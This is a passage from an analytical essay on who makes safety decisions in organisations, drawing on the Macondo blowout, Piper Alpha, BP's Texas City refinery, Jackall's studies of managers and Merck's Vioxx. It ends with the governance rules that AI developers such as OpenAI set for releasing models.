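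This complicates Weick and Sutcliffe's advice to let the best-informed person decide. BP's men deferred to the person they took for an expert, and his long experience gave them misplaced confidence. They also had nothing to check his judgment against, because neither company had a standard procedure for the test or trained people to interpret it, and the final written instructions did not say what pressure would count as a failure.

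### Hopkins on reporting lines and consensus

In *Decisões desastrosas* (2022), the Portuguese edition of a book he published in 2012, Hopkins argues that investigators have to find out why people's mistaken decisions made sense to them at the time, and what in their organisation encouraged them to think that way.

He puts much of the blame on the engineers' reporting line. According to JPT's review of the book, they answered to the managers of business units, not to senior engineers. Ingersoll and colleagues trace this arrangement to the 1990s, when BP moved decisions from headquarters to the managers of individual sites, who promised to meet performance targets, and tied the pay of everyone at a site to the results. An engineer who delayed a well could therefore annoy his boss and reduce his own and his colleagues' pay.

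Hopkins also blames decisions by consensus. When a small group has to agree, each member can assume that someone else has thought the matter through, and the group's agreement replaces a check by an outsider. No one person decided that the log was unnecessary. The same team that declared the cement a success also decided that it did not need testing.

The engineers could accept a difficult cement job because they saw it as a financial risk. They expected a later test to reveal any bad cement, which they would then pay to repair. This would have been reasonable if the later checks had been independent. Suppose the cement fails one time in ten, and a log and a pressure test each miss a failure one time in ten. If the checks are independent, bad cement goes undetected one time in a thousand. But if everyone's confidence in the cement leads them to skip the log and explain away the pressure test,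 the chance of an undetected failure is close to one in ten.

Some of the evidence fits Hopkins's argument well. While BP planned a well, its engineers had the main responsibility, and reviewers from outside the team had to approve the plan. Once drilling began, that responsibility passed to the operations team and the outside reviews stopped. Almost every decision that the Chief Counsel thought might have contributed to the blowout came after that change. The day after Guide rejected the extra centralizers, he complained to Sims about a "huge level of paranoia from engineering leadership".

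Other evidence fits less well, because the engineers were not united against the operations side. Morel doubted that the extra centralizers were necessary, and Cocales came to agree with Guide. Guide mentioned time, but his fear that the centralizers would jam the casing was an engineering argument. Independent experts did not always recommend caution either. Earlier that week, BP's team had leaned towards a type of casing that was easier to cement, until an in-house cementing specialist corrected the figures in Halliburton's model. The new results favoured the original, harder-to-cement design, and BP went back to it. If the engineers had reported to a senior engineer, Gagliano's warning might have reached someone with no stake in the schedule, but that person could still have sided with Guide.

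### Three companies

Hopkins's argument is mostly about BP, but BP's contractors also had knowledge and authority. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that in 2008 BP planned to specify which risks and safeguards it would manage and which its contractors would, but never carried out the plan. BP had also developed a stronger system for managing risk after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, but Macondo did not benefit from it. Transocean had stricter risk policies at headquarters than it applied on the rig.

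Halliburton added nitrogen bubbles to the cement to make it lighter, and the resulting foam had to stay stable until it hardened. Two tests in February indicated that it would not. Halliburton sent BP one of these results in an email attachment, without comment, and the National Commission found no evidence that anyone at BP looked at it. A test in April also failed, and the Commission does not believe that Halliburton told BP. Halliburton changed the test conditions and ran the test again, but may have pumped the cement before it had the result. BP was already unhappy enough with Gagliano's work to have asked Halliburton to reassign him, yet its engineers did not review his cement design closely.

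BP and Transocean could each believe that somebody else was checking. The same thing happened after an earlier scare on 8 March, when oil or gas entered the well and the crew failed to notice for half an hour. Oil & Gas Journal's *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011) says that BP did not investigate why the crew had missed it. But Guide asked Transocean's rig manager how the crew could get better at recognising hazards, and the manager replied that nobody could think of anything they were not already doing.

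After the blowout, BP's contractors played down their own authority. Halliburton said its job was to pump what the operator ordered. Transocean said its drillers were tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret a complex pressure test. The Chief Counsel found Transocean's claim hard to believe, since spotting a leak was part of the drillers' ordinary work and they had apparently volunteered an interpretation of the test that night. BP's staff had trusted them to interpret it. The Commission blamed management failures at all three companies.

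### Was the crew the wrong place to look?

Earl Boebert and James Blossom, two systems engineers who went through the evidence from the later civil trial, argue in *Deepwater Horizon: A Systems Analysis of the Macondo Disaster* (2016) that the blowout came from engineering and corporate decisions that each looked harmless and were dangerous only in combination. They reject the usual explanation, that a crew under pressure to cut costs made a string of mistakes. They think it focuses too much on the rig, and argue that it grew out of the legal and public relations fight over who would pay.

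The Deepwater Horizon was to seal the Macondo well and leave, so that a cheaper rig could finish the work. BP's engineers in Houston decided that, before adding a second cement plug, the crew would replace the mud in the top 3,300 feet of the well with seawater and clear the mud from the pipe up to the rig. During this work, the doubtful cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier in the casing, so the crew's safety that evening depended on how a few tired men read one gauge. Merrick Kelley, a BP specialist, said that he had recommended a plug about 1,300 feet down, which would have left more mud in place. The team rewrote the procedure several times in two weeks, apparently without a formal risk assessment, and the well site leaders first saw the final version on the morning of the accident.

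The crew's error still mattered. The test revealed the leak three times, and the blowout would probably not have happened if they had accepted the results. The National Academies, which advise the US government, concluded that the decision to go ahead anyway triggered the accident.

Boebert and Blossom's point is a strong reason to doubt that a better reporting line would have been enough. Engineers refer a decision to a senior colleague when it looks risky, and few of these decisions looked risky on their own. Someone had to consider the combined risk, but the Chief Counsel found no sign that anyone at BP had ever listed all the risks to the cement, let alone judged them together.

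### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion set fire to the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil through pipelines connected to Piper Alpha's, and they kept pumping while it burned. Their managers could see that there was an emergency but hesitated to stop, whereas at Macondo nobody with the power to stop knew there was one. The pressure from the pumping drove oil back through Piper Alpha's broken pipes and into the fire.

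The managers of both platforms could have stopped production themselves. But stopping was expensive, restarting was slow, and they looked to their superiors onshore for permission first. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the delay. It is hard to say how many lives a faster shutdown would have saved, because the worst of the fire came from high-pressure gas pipelines that nobody could have emptied quickly.

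Vidrine and Kaluza should have called shore but did not, while the managers of Claymore and Tartan lost time by calling. A rule requiring staff to refer every hard decision to their superiors would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second. Asking for a second opinion before going ahead does little harm, but asking for permission to stop can do a great deal.

### Informal decisions and unchecked rules

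A few people at BP made the centralizer decision informally, by phone and email, without using a written procedure that might have slowed them down. The pressure test was partly formal. Everyone knew who had to approve the result, but nobody had written down what a good result was, so they relied on a confident colleague's judgment.

BP's team made a formal decision to cancel the log, following a rule it had written in advance. The decision was wrong because nobody outside the team had asked whether the rule measured the right thing. Better record-keeping would not have helped. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its safety framework allows a launch whenever a model passes tests for the dangers the developer anticipated. Its staff could follow the framework exactly and still release a model with a danger that nobody had tested for.

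## Who decided in chemical plants and refineries?

In chemical plants and refineries, equipment can decay for a decade before it fails, and by then the managers who chose not to repair it may have changed jobs several times. The decisions that led to the Macondo blowout, by contrast, took weeks, and most of the people who made them worked together.

In *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Jackall studied how managers in large American companies decide what is right. He interviewed people at every level of two industrial firms and a public relations agency. One firm was a chemical company owned by a conglomerate, and he gave the company and its parent invented names. In *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), he recalled that he had also studied 18 whistleblowers and gathered material at 36 other companies, which ultimately refused him full access.

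Companies that let a sociologist study them may differ from those that don't. Jackall also disguised the companies he studied, so nobody can check what their managers told him against minutes or budgets. His book is better evidence of how managers thought about decisions than of who made any particular one.

Managers told him that a superior sets a goal, such as selling a plant, and leaves the method to a subordinate. The superior takes the credit if it works, and shares it as he likes, but can blame the subordinate if it fails. One executive at the chemical company explained that a boss who gives exact instructions has a personal stake in the work, and so loses the right to reprimand whoever carried them out.

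Vagueness also protects a superior from what Jackall calls "guilty knowledge". The superior asks for a subordinate's best thinking and keeps sending it back as not good enough until the subordinate works out the solution the superior wanted, so the superior never has to learn what harm that solution will do.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior lacks the facts only because learning them takes effort. Jackall's executives would rather not know about a danger, because once they know, they must either pay to remove it or be held responsible for leaving it. These two kinds of ignorance are hard to tell apart until somebody sends the superior a written warning.

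### The coke battery

One of Jackall's cases concerns the chemical company's coke plant. Its most important equipment was a battery, a set of ovens that bake coal into coke for steelmaking. In 1975 the battery was weakening, and managers at headquarters had to decide whether to spend about $6 million restoring it. The chief executive had told everyone to put off unnecessary capital spending, so anyone who approved the repair would have to argue that it was necessary and take the blame if the chief executive disagreed.

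Nobody decided. According to *Prussia meets Versailles* (2022), a review of the book, the managers did not want to be responsible for replacing the battery, so they paid for small repairs until it collapsed in 1979. The company then broke its contract with a steelmaker and violated pollution rules, and the total cost was more than $100 million.

If the battery had a one in ten chance of collapsing each year, waiting would cost the company an expected $10 million a year, more than the whole repair. But a manager who planned to change jobs in two years would have an 81% chance (0.9²) of leaving before a collapse. If he paid for the repair, he would get no credit for preventing one. Jackall found that few companies track who made which mistake, so managers who rise quickly can "outrun their mistakes".

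The chief executive gave a general instruction about money, and the managers at headquarters decided to apply it to the battery. They knew about the battery when they delayed the repair. The chief executive didn't reject the repair himself, and may never have heard of it.

Jackall's case is mainly about wasted money, but old batteries can also be dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that after a 2025 explosion at U.S. Steel's Clairton plant, the company traced the gas to a broken valve in the plant's oldest battery.

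### A quarter off the budget

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Amoco had owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents, so outsiders can see who asked for money and who responded to those requests.

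Operators were restarting a unit that processed ingredients for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower's level gauge could not measure above about nine feet, and it was wrongly calibrated. Fifteen minutes before the explosion, it showed about eight feet and falling, when the liquid had actually reached 158 feet. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into a drum, shot out of the drum's tall, open stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

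Soon after the merger, BP's chief executive, John Browne, ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. The head of BP's refining and marketing business told his executives to treat the figure as a directive. But the executives in London let each refinery choose what to cut. At Texas City, managers reduced maintenance, inspection and engineering staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. The refinery's fixed costs fell by 23% in a year.

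Executives in London could quickly see whether a refinery had cut its costs by a quarter, but they could not easily see whether it was still inspecting its pipes. They set the budget, and managers in Texas decided how to spend it, so a budget cut could end fire drills without anyone in London deciding to end them.

This supports Perrow's view that people at the top set the goals and everyone else adapts. But refinery managers had some discretion over how they responded to the target. The head of one BP refinery thought the cut was unsafe because it followed years of earlier cuts, and refused to carry it out in full. An internal BP study later found that the prevailing culture at Texas City was to "accept cost reductions without challenge". Texas City's managers therefore share responsibility for what they cut, even though they did not choose the total amount.

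An AI developer could control its safety team in the same way. Safety tests need chips and staff time, and an executive who sets the team's share of both for the year never has to refuse a particular test. The team has to choose which tests to drop, so someone looking for a decision in which the executive overruled the team would not find one.

### Warnings and replies

In 2002, a new director of BP's plants around Houston found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study counted more than 80 leaks of oil and gas products in two years, warned of a major accident, and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Executives in London saw the study. BP's vice president for refining asked how the site had "gotten into such a poor state", and a second study found that capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000. That October, the refining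 leadership told managers that its finances were in "crisis mode". The manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded then stopped new training courses and made other cuts to save money.

At least in 2002, these executives were willing to learn about risks they could be blamed for. They received a warning, asked for more detail and got it, but still demanded savings.

In July 2004, after two major accidents that spring, the head of refining and marketing visited the Texas City refinery. Local managers showed him a "best ever" injury rate and a new goal of cutting maintenance spending to close a 25% gap with similar refineries. In September, an accident killed two workers, bringing the year's deaths to three. In November, the refinery's leaders showed their supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work".

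The refining executives nevertheless asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The refinery's manager objected that this was too deep for a plant in such poor condition, and won back less than half of the money. In February 2005, visiting executives heard the results of a staff survey, including concerns about the condition of the refinery, budget cuts and the pressure to produce. Local managers asked them for $41 million more in the following year's budget. The site's safety manager wrote that month that the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger happening". On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

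Executives had considered stepping in, but the vice president responsible for safety in refining said they held off because injury rates had improved. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so they are a poor guide to the risk of explosions, which are rare. A refinery can prevent many falls while its pipes corrode. BP's bonus plan encouraged the mistake by giving cost measures a weight of 50% and safety a weight of 10%, and for 2003–2004 the injury rate was the plan's only safety measure.

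BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation. The panel (2007) found serious problems at all five of the company's American refineries. According to Izundu in Oil & Gas Journal, it concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable control of major hazards. The panel also found that the way BP organised safety work had produced "a number of weak process safety voices", meaning that specialists in preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases could not influence strategic decisions. After merging with Amoco, BP had broken up Amoco's central safety organisation, whose specialists reported to a senior vice president, and spread the work among its businesses.

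The warnings also became weaker as they moved up the company. Staff combined the refineries' safety reports into a summary for the chief executive. The 2004 summary described "real advancements" and left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths. Browne may therefore have known less than the refining executives who had visited the site, though he had set the first target himself.

BP denied that its budgets had made the refinery less safe. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that BP's spokesman argued the company's own accident investigation had not found funding to be a root cause. Maintenance spending also supported the executives' case. It rose by 33% at Texas City in 2003 and 2004, and an industry comparison showed that it was already higher than at similar refineries.

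But much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. A refinery that has put off repairs for ten years also needs more maintenance than one that has kept up with them, so the comparison could not show that Texas City was spending enough. BP could have afforded to spend more, since the refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004.

Managers also had the same reason to delay as the managers Jackall studied. The Baker panel counted nine plant managers at Texas City since 1997. The consultants who ran the staff survey reported that managers found it easier to cut spending on equipment maintenance because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

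### Nobody looked, or nobody paid

BP's engineers had better information than the executives in London, but this gave them real authority over only some decisions and very little over others, as the tower and the stack show.

The written instructions were to fill the tower to about six and a half feet. In 15 of the 19 startups between April 2000 and the accident, operators filled it beyond the range of the gauge. They knew that too little liquid could damage the furnace but did not understand the danger of too much. The control computer recorded what they did, yet engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of it. The operators had in effect changed the safety rules for the unit because nobody above them checked. They could have followed the original instructions without new equipment, but someone would have had to fix the problems that made the liquid level hard to control.

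People had been trying to replace stacks like this one since 1991. Amoco's safety standard called for phasing them out in favour of safer systems such as flares, which burn escaping gas before it can form a cloud. In 1993 Amoco dropped a project to replace the refinery's stacks because it would have cost $400 million. In early 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it large enough for this unit too. A smaller line would save $150,000. The refinery manager told them to stick to the approved project and "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".

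The unit never got its flare. It is unclear how much of the disaster a flare would have prevented, since the system would also have needed a drum large enough to hold the liquid. But people at the refinery knew about the problem and proposed a solution, and managers turned it down largely because of cost.

To tell these situations apart, an investigator can look for a request and a reply. If engineers or operators decide because nobody above them checks, there will be no request for permission, and there will be records that no manager opened. If they know about a danger but can't get the money to fix it, there will usually be a proposal with a price, followed by a refusal or silence. Silence counts as a reply when the person who received the proposal could have paid for it.

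Control room staffing is an example of managers' silence. On the day of the explosion, one operator was running three units and a startup after 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts. BP had merged two control jobs into one in 1999. Reviewers that year and in 2001 recommended a second operator during startups, and a supervisor raised the problem again in November 2004. Managers never carried out the recommendation for this part of the unit.

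When staff make no request, it is harder to tell why. After three accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, senior BP safety engineers wrote that cost pressures had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and that "eventually staff stopped asking". An investigator who read only the last year's emails might conclude that staff had been free to decide, though earlier budgets and rejected proposals could show that they had given up asking.

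The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed several thousand people, is harder to classify. Three systems that might have reduced the leak were out of service or not ready that night: a refrigeration unit for keeping the chemical cold, a scrubber for neutralising escaping gas, and a flare. Union Carbide, the American parent, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. It said the subsidiary's managers had been in charge, while the Indian government argued that the parent had controlled the business. Knowing who switched off the equipment would not be enough to settle the dispute, because a local manager might have done it to meet a budget set by someone else. Union Carbide settled with the government in 1989, before the question went to trial.

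## Who decided in drug companies?

BP's managers could put off a repair or cancel a cement test without asking anyone outside the company. A drug company has less freedom, because it cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. But the FDA bases its judgment mainly on trials that the company designs and pays for. Before the agency sees any results, people at the company have chosen which patients to study, what to compare the drug with and which problems to count.

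Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how much those choices matter. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it. Lawsuits and a Senate inquiry made many of Merck's internal messages public.

### Which patients to study

Vioxx relieved pain no better than older drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen, but Merck hoped it would be easier on the stomach. The older drugs block two enzymes. One causes pain and swelling, and the other protects the stomach and helps blood clot. Vioxx blocks only the first, so it should cause less bleeding. But the older drugs also make clots less likely, so they might prevent some heart attacks that Vioxx would not.

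Merck's scientists saw this difficulty by November 1996, while planning a large trial. They had to decide whether patients could take low-dose aspirin, which many people use to protect their hearts. Aspirin can make the stomach bleed, so allowing it might hide Vioxx's advantage. But without aspirin, patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks, which one scientist wrote would "kill the drug". Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who had read the internal emails, described this risk at the Senate Finance Committee's hearing *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). He testified that the scientists also explored leaving out people with weak hearts, so that the problem would not be evident.

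Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, replied that in 1996 the scientists expected the older drugs to protect the heart and had no theory that Vioxx could harm it. Singh accepted that nobody knew of such harm then, but thought Merck should have tested Vioxx on the kind of people who would later take it.

The trial, called VIGOR, compared Vioxx with naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. It excluded anyone who took aspirin or had recently been diagnosed with heart disease. The FDA later defended excluding aspirin users because bleeding caused by aspirin would have confused the results. But in one study of ordinary patients, 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major heart or artery disease.

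Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, estimated what would happen if 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year. About eight fewer would have serious stomach problems, but six more would have heart attacks. Naproxen users in ordinary practice had 11.6 heart attacks per 1,000 a year, about eight times the rate among those in the trial. If Vioxx only doubled that higher rate, it would cause about 12 extra heart attacks per 1,000 users a year. Patients in ordinary practice might also have had more stomach problems for Vioxx to prevent, but VIGOR could not show whether they did.

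### What the regulator would accept

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency influences far more decisions than it makes. A company that expects a rejection may abandon a drug or run a larger trial before applying, so counting the applications the FDA rejects understates its power. Companies also adopt the agency's ideas about what makes a trial convincing, and their scientists come to treat them as ordinary good practice.

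VIGOR fits this account. In Merck's early trials, doctors who looked inside patients' stomachs found fewer ulcers with Vioxx than with ibuprofen. Sandra Kweder, who spoke for the FDA at the Senate hearing, said this evidence was too weak for the agency to let Merck claim a benefit. To make the claim, Merck needed a large trial that counted actual illness, and it started VIGOR before the FDA had ruled on the drug.

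The FDA set no similar condition about the heart. Its medical reviewer had noticed that 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx (0.74%) had heart attacks, strokes or similar problems, against one of 412 (0.24%) on a placebo. If Vioxx did not affect the risk, the placebo group would still have had one or none of those 13 cases about 23% of the time. The reviewer wrote that only a larger database could settle the question. The FDA approved Vioxx without waiting for one, though Kweder testified that officials knew about VIGOR and expected it to provide more safety data.

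Merck therefore had to study the stomach closely to get something it wanted from the FDA, but it could get approval without a large study of the heart.

### How to explain a bad result

Merck learned the first results of VIGOR, its trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, in March 2000. Vioxx had halved serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to the article that Merck scientists and academics published that November. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the Vioxx figure as 0.5%. The article left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. They happened after the cut-off date for counting heart problems, which was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems. A Merck memo shows that at least two of the article's authors knew about them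 more than four months before publication.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck concluded that naproxen prevented them. Gilmartin gave two main reasons. Naproxen taken twice a day affects clotting much as aspirin does, and Merck had found no more heart trouble with Vioxx than with a placebo in two trials on people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems.

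Naproxen alone could explain a fivefold difference in heart attacks only if it prevented 80% of them. Merck's scientists had assumed in 1996 that aspirin prevented 25% to 30%. If naproxen prevented 30% and Vioxx was harmless, patients on Vioxx would have had about 1.4 times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen (1/0.7), not five times. There were only 24 heart attacks in the whole trial, so chance could have widened the gap, and naproxen could have explained part of it. Merck's theory was therefore reasonable to test, but Merck said in a May 2001 press release that Vioxx had a "favorable" safety record for the heart. The FDA wrote to Merck that September that this claim was "simply incomprehensible".

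Merck also influenced what outside researchers wrote. A study it sponsored in 1996–97 found that Vioxx roughly halved urinary traces of prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots. This suggested that Vioxx might cause heart attacks directly. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports that, at Merck's request, the academic authors replaced a statement that Vioxx had decreased the body's production of prostacyclin with one that the enzyme it blocks "may play a role" in that production. Krumholz and colleagues had worked for people suing Merck, which gave them access to the emails and a reason to be critical.

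In ADVANTAGE, another Vioxx trial, the first author of the published paper had even less control. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, quotes him as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial, then wrote the first draft of the paper and sent it to him to edit. His name on the paper is poor evidence that he decided what went into it.

Singh had given lectures sponsored by Merck, and when he kept asking for VIGOR's data on blood pressure and heart failure, he was warned of serious consequences. A Merck vice president called Singh's superiors at Stanford to complain. Stanford protested to Gilmartin, who stopped the threats at once. But Gilmartin himself had complained about the cardiologist Eric Topol to the chairman of the trustees at Topol's hospital, Topol told HealthDay in *Vioxx Drama Echoes Earlier Concerns About Missing Data*. Topol had published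 an analysis critical of Vioxx.

### Twenty-two months to change a label

Merck sent the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000. The agency's outside advisers discussed them in February 2001, and the new label appeared in April 2002. Singh called the process a negotiation in which a company that disagrees with the FDA can stall. Gilmartin said it took that long to analyse a confusing result and answer the FDA's requests for more data. Whoever was responsible, the delay benefited Merck, which sold about $200 million of Vioxx a month at the 2003 rate of $2.5 billion a year.

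Merck and the FDA also discussed where on the label to mention the heart attacks. The FDA's own heart specialist had recommended a prominent warning, according to Singh, but the agency agreed to list them under "precautions". Kweder thought the distinction was not very helpful to doctors. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, believed that the strongest type of warning, printed in a black box, would have stopped Merck from advertising Vioxx to the public.

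Before approval, Merck had to show that Vioxx was safe enough. After approval, the burden of proof fell on anyone who thought it was dangerous, much as it had fallen on Thiokol's engineers the night before Challenger's launch. Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug on sale as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't, which takes a very large study. Reports from doctors were unlikely to provide that proof. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, and doctors who often see heart attacks have little reason to suspect a painkiller.

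The FDA also had a problem with reporting lines, because the office that had approved Vioxx decided what to do about its dangers and Graham's office could only advise. In 2004 his study of patient records from a large health plan linked Vioxx to heart attacks. He testified that his managers pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that one of them called the study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. The FDA said that colleagues raised scientific objections and he revised his conclusions voluntarily.

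Carpenter's emphasis on reputation helps explain why an agency might resist such a finding. The FDA's authority depends on people believing that it approves drugs carefully, and each dangerous drug it has approved weakens that belief. Graham said that reviewers saw a drug they had approved as if it were their own child.

### The trial nobody ran

In August 2001 Topol and two colleagues called for a trial designed to measure the heart risk in patients who already had heart disease. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), Topol argued that the FDA should have demanded such a trial and that Merck could have paid for it with a fraction of its advertising budget, which exceeded $100 million a year.

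Merck had considered a study of this kind. Singh cited a newspaper report of a slide prepared for a meeting of senior executives. According to the slide, there was "no compelling marketing need for such a study" and the study's implied message was "not favorable". The slide is strong evidence that marketing was a factor in the decision, but Singh did not say who rejected the study.

Part of Merck's defence was that a long placebo trial would be unethical because it would leave people with arthritis in pain. That argument applies only to trials in people who need a painkiller, and Merck was already giving placebos to people who did not. Merck later agreed with the FDA to look for heart problems across three large placebo trials, including APPROVe, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon.

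In the APPROVe trial of about 2,600 patients, 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, against 1.9% of those on the placebo. The difference emerged after 18 months. The outside board monitoring patients' safety told Merck about it on 23 September 2004, and a week later Merck announced that it was withdrawing Vioxx, which the FDA had not ordered it to do. Gilmartin testified that Merck could probably have kept selling the drug with a new label, but that patients had other drugs to choose from.

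Kweder credited the FDA's vigilance in requiring long trials, while Singh called the discovery a lucky break. The plan to combine the three trials partly supports Kweder's view, but APPROVe had begun enrolling patients a month before Merck saw VIGOR's results, and its main purpose was to win approval for a new use. In both VIGOR and APPROVe, Merck found evidence about the heart while trying to prove something else to the FDA.

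### Did Merck's managers know?

After the withdrawal, Merck's board commissioned an investigation by John Martin, a former federal judge. His team interviewed more than 150 witnesses over 20 months, at a cost of $21 million. The investigation concluded that management had acted with integrity and had "legitimate reasons" for its decisions, given what it knew at the time (Claims Journal, 2006). The investigators found that Merck's scientists had sincerely believed the naproxen explanation, though it was mistaken. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006), they traced questionable tactics for winning over doctors to the sales staff and found no evidence that senior managers had encouraged those tactics.

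Mark Lanier, a lawyer for patients, asked whether anyone would trust a jury he had paid $21 million. The payment to the investigators is a reason for caution, but they did criticise public statements that had played down the risk, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*.

The board had also asked a narrow question. William Bowen, the director who oversaw the inquiry, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, that the board mainly wanted to know whether senior people had knowingly put patients at risk when they should not have. Topol accused Merck of putting sales ahead of finding out whether Vioxx was dangerous. Managers can do that without knowingly endangering patients, because a company that believes a comforting explanation has little reason to pay for a trial that might disprove it.

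Gilmartin's testimony shows how little a chief executive may know about his company's research. Merck had paid for a study of patient records that, according to Graham, found much the same heart risk as his own study. Graham understood that Merck had the results by November 2003. A year later, Gilmartin told the Senate that he did not know the results and had learned of the study only while preparing for the hearing. The managers Jackall studied would have recognised the advantage of not knowing, but a chief executive with 60,000 employees could also have missed the study by accident.

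Chemistry World reports that Merck won most of the cases that went to trial and then agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle.

### What an outside veto changed

The FDA's power over approval did force Merck to give its evidence to people outside the company. Two FDA reviewers wrote that they had doubts about Vioxx's effect on the heart, and Topol's team based its 2001 analysis on data that the agency had made public. Outsiders could therefore challenge Merck about Vioxx years before any court released an email. By contrast, only BP and its contractors knew of the warnings about Macondo's cement until after the blowout.

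Merck still controlled most of the evidence under debate. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to require studies and label changes after a drug goes on sale. Psaty told Knox (2007), a reporter for NPR, that any future failure would not be for lack of authority. But officials can order a study only if they suspect a danger, and much of the evidence for that suspicion still comes from the drug's maker.

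If a government had to approve AI models before release but left the tests to developers, it would face the same difficulty. A developer that had to show its model would not help anyone make a pathogen would probably test for that thoroughly. It would have much less reason to pay for a large study of some other danger, particularly if its own researchers thought the study might stop the launch.

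## Who is supposed to decide at AI developers, on paper and in law?

Drug companies need the FDA's approval before they sell a drug, but no American law requires AI developers to get approval before they sell a model. Developers have therefore written most of the rules about who may release a dangerous model themselves. Each large developer publishes a safety framework, a policy that specifies the safeguards a model needs if it has certain abilities and, sometimes, who has to approve a release.

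### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI itself. OpenAI must not release a model above a High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model passes a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

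OpenAI's staff write up their tests of the model and its safeguards in two reports. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads them and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. Its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. He also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The framework does not let the group "filibuster", so he can decide without it.

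OpenAI's board of directors can reverse his decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI announced in *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee would be independent and chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning specialist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases.

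The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published conditions under which the committee belongs to the foundation and can order extra safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings but is not one of its directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider the foundation's mission and not the shareholders' profits.

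A committee of outsiders can halt a launch that the chief executive wants, but it would first need to know of a reason to do so. It depends heavily on briefings from the executives whose decisions it reviews, and the framework gives it no staff of its own to test a model. NASA's senior officials could also have stopped the Challenger launch, but nobody had told them about the engineers' objections.

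OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California and European Union (EU) law. It covers smaller disasters, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing risk for EU purposes. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, and under that framework the chief executive decides.

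He also has a large say over the rules, because the advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and he approves them like any other decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. By then, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

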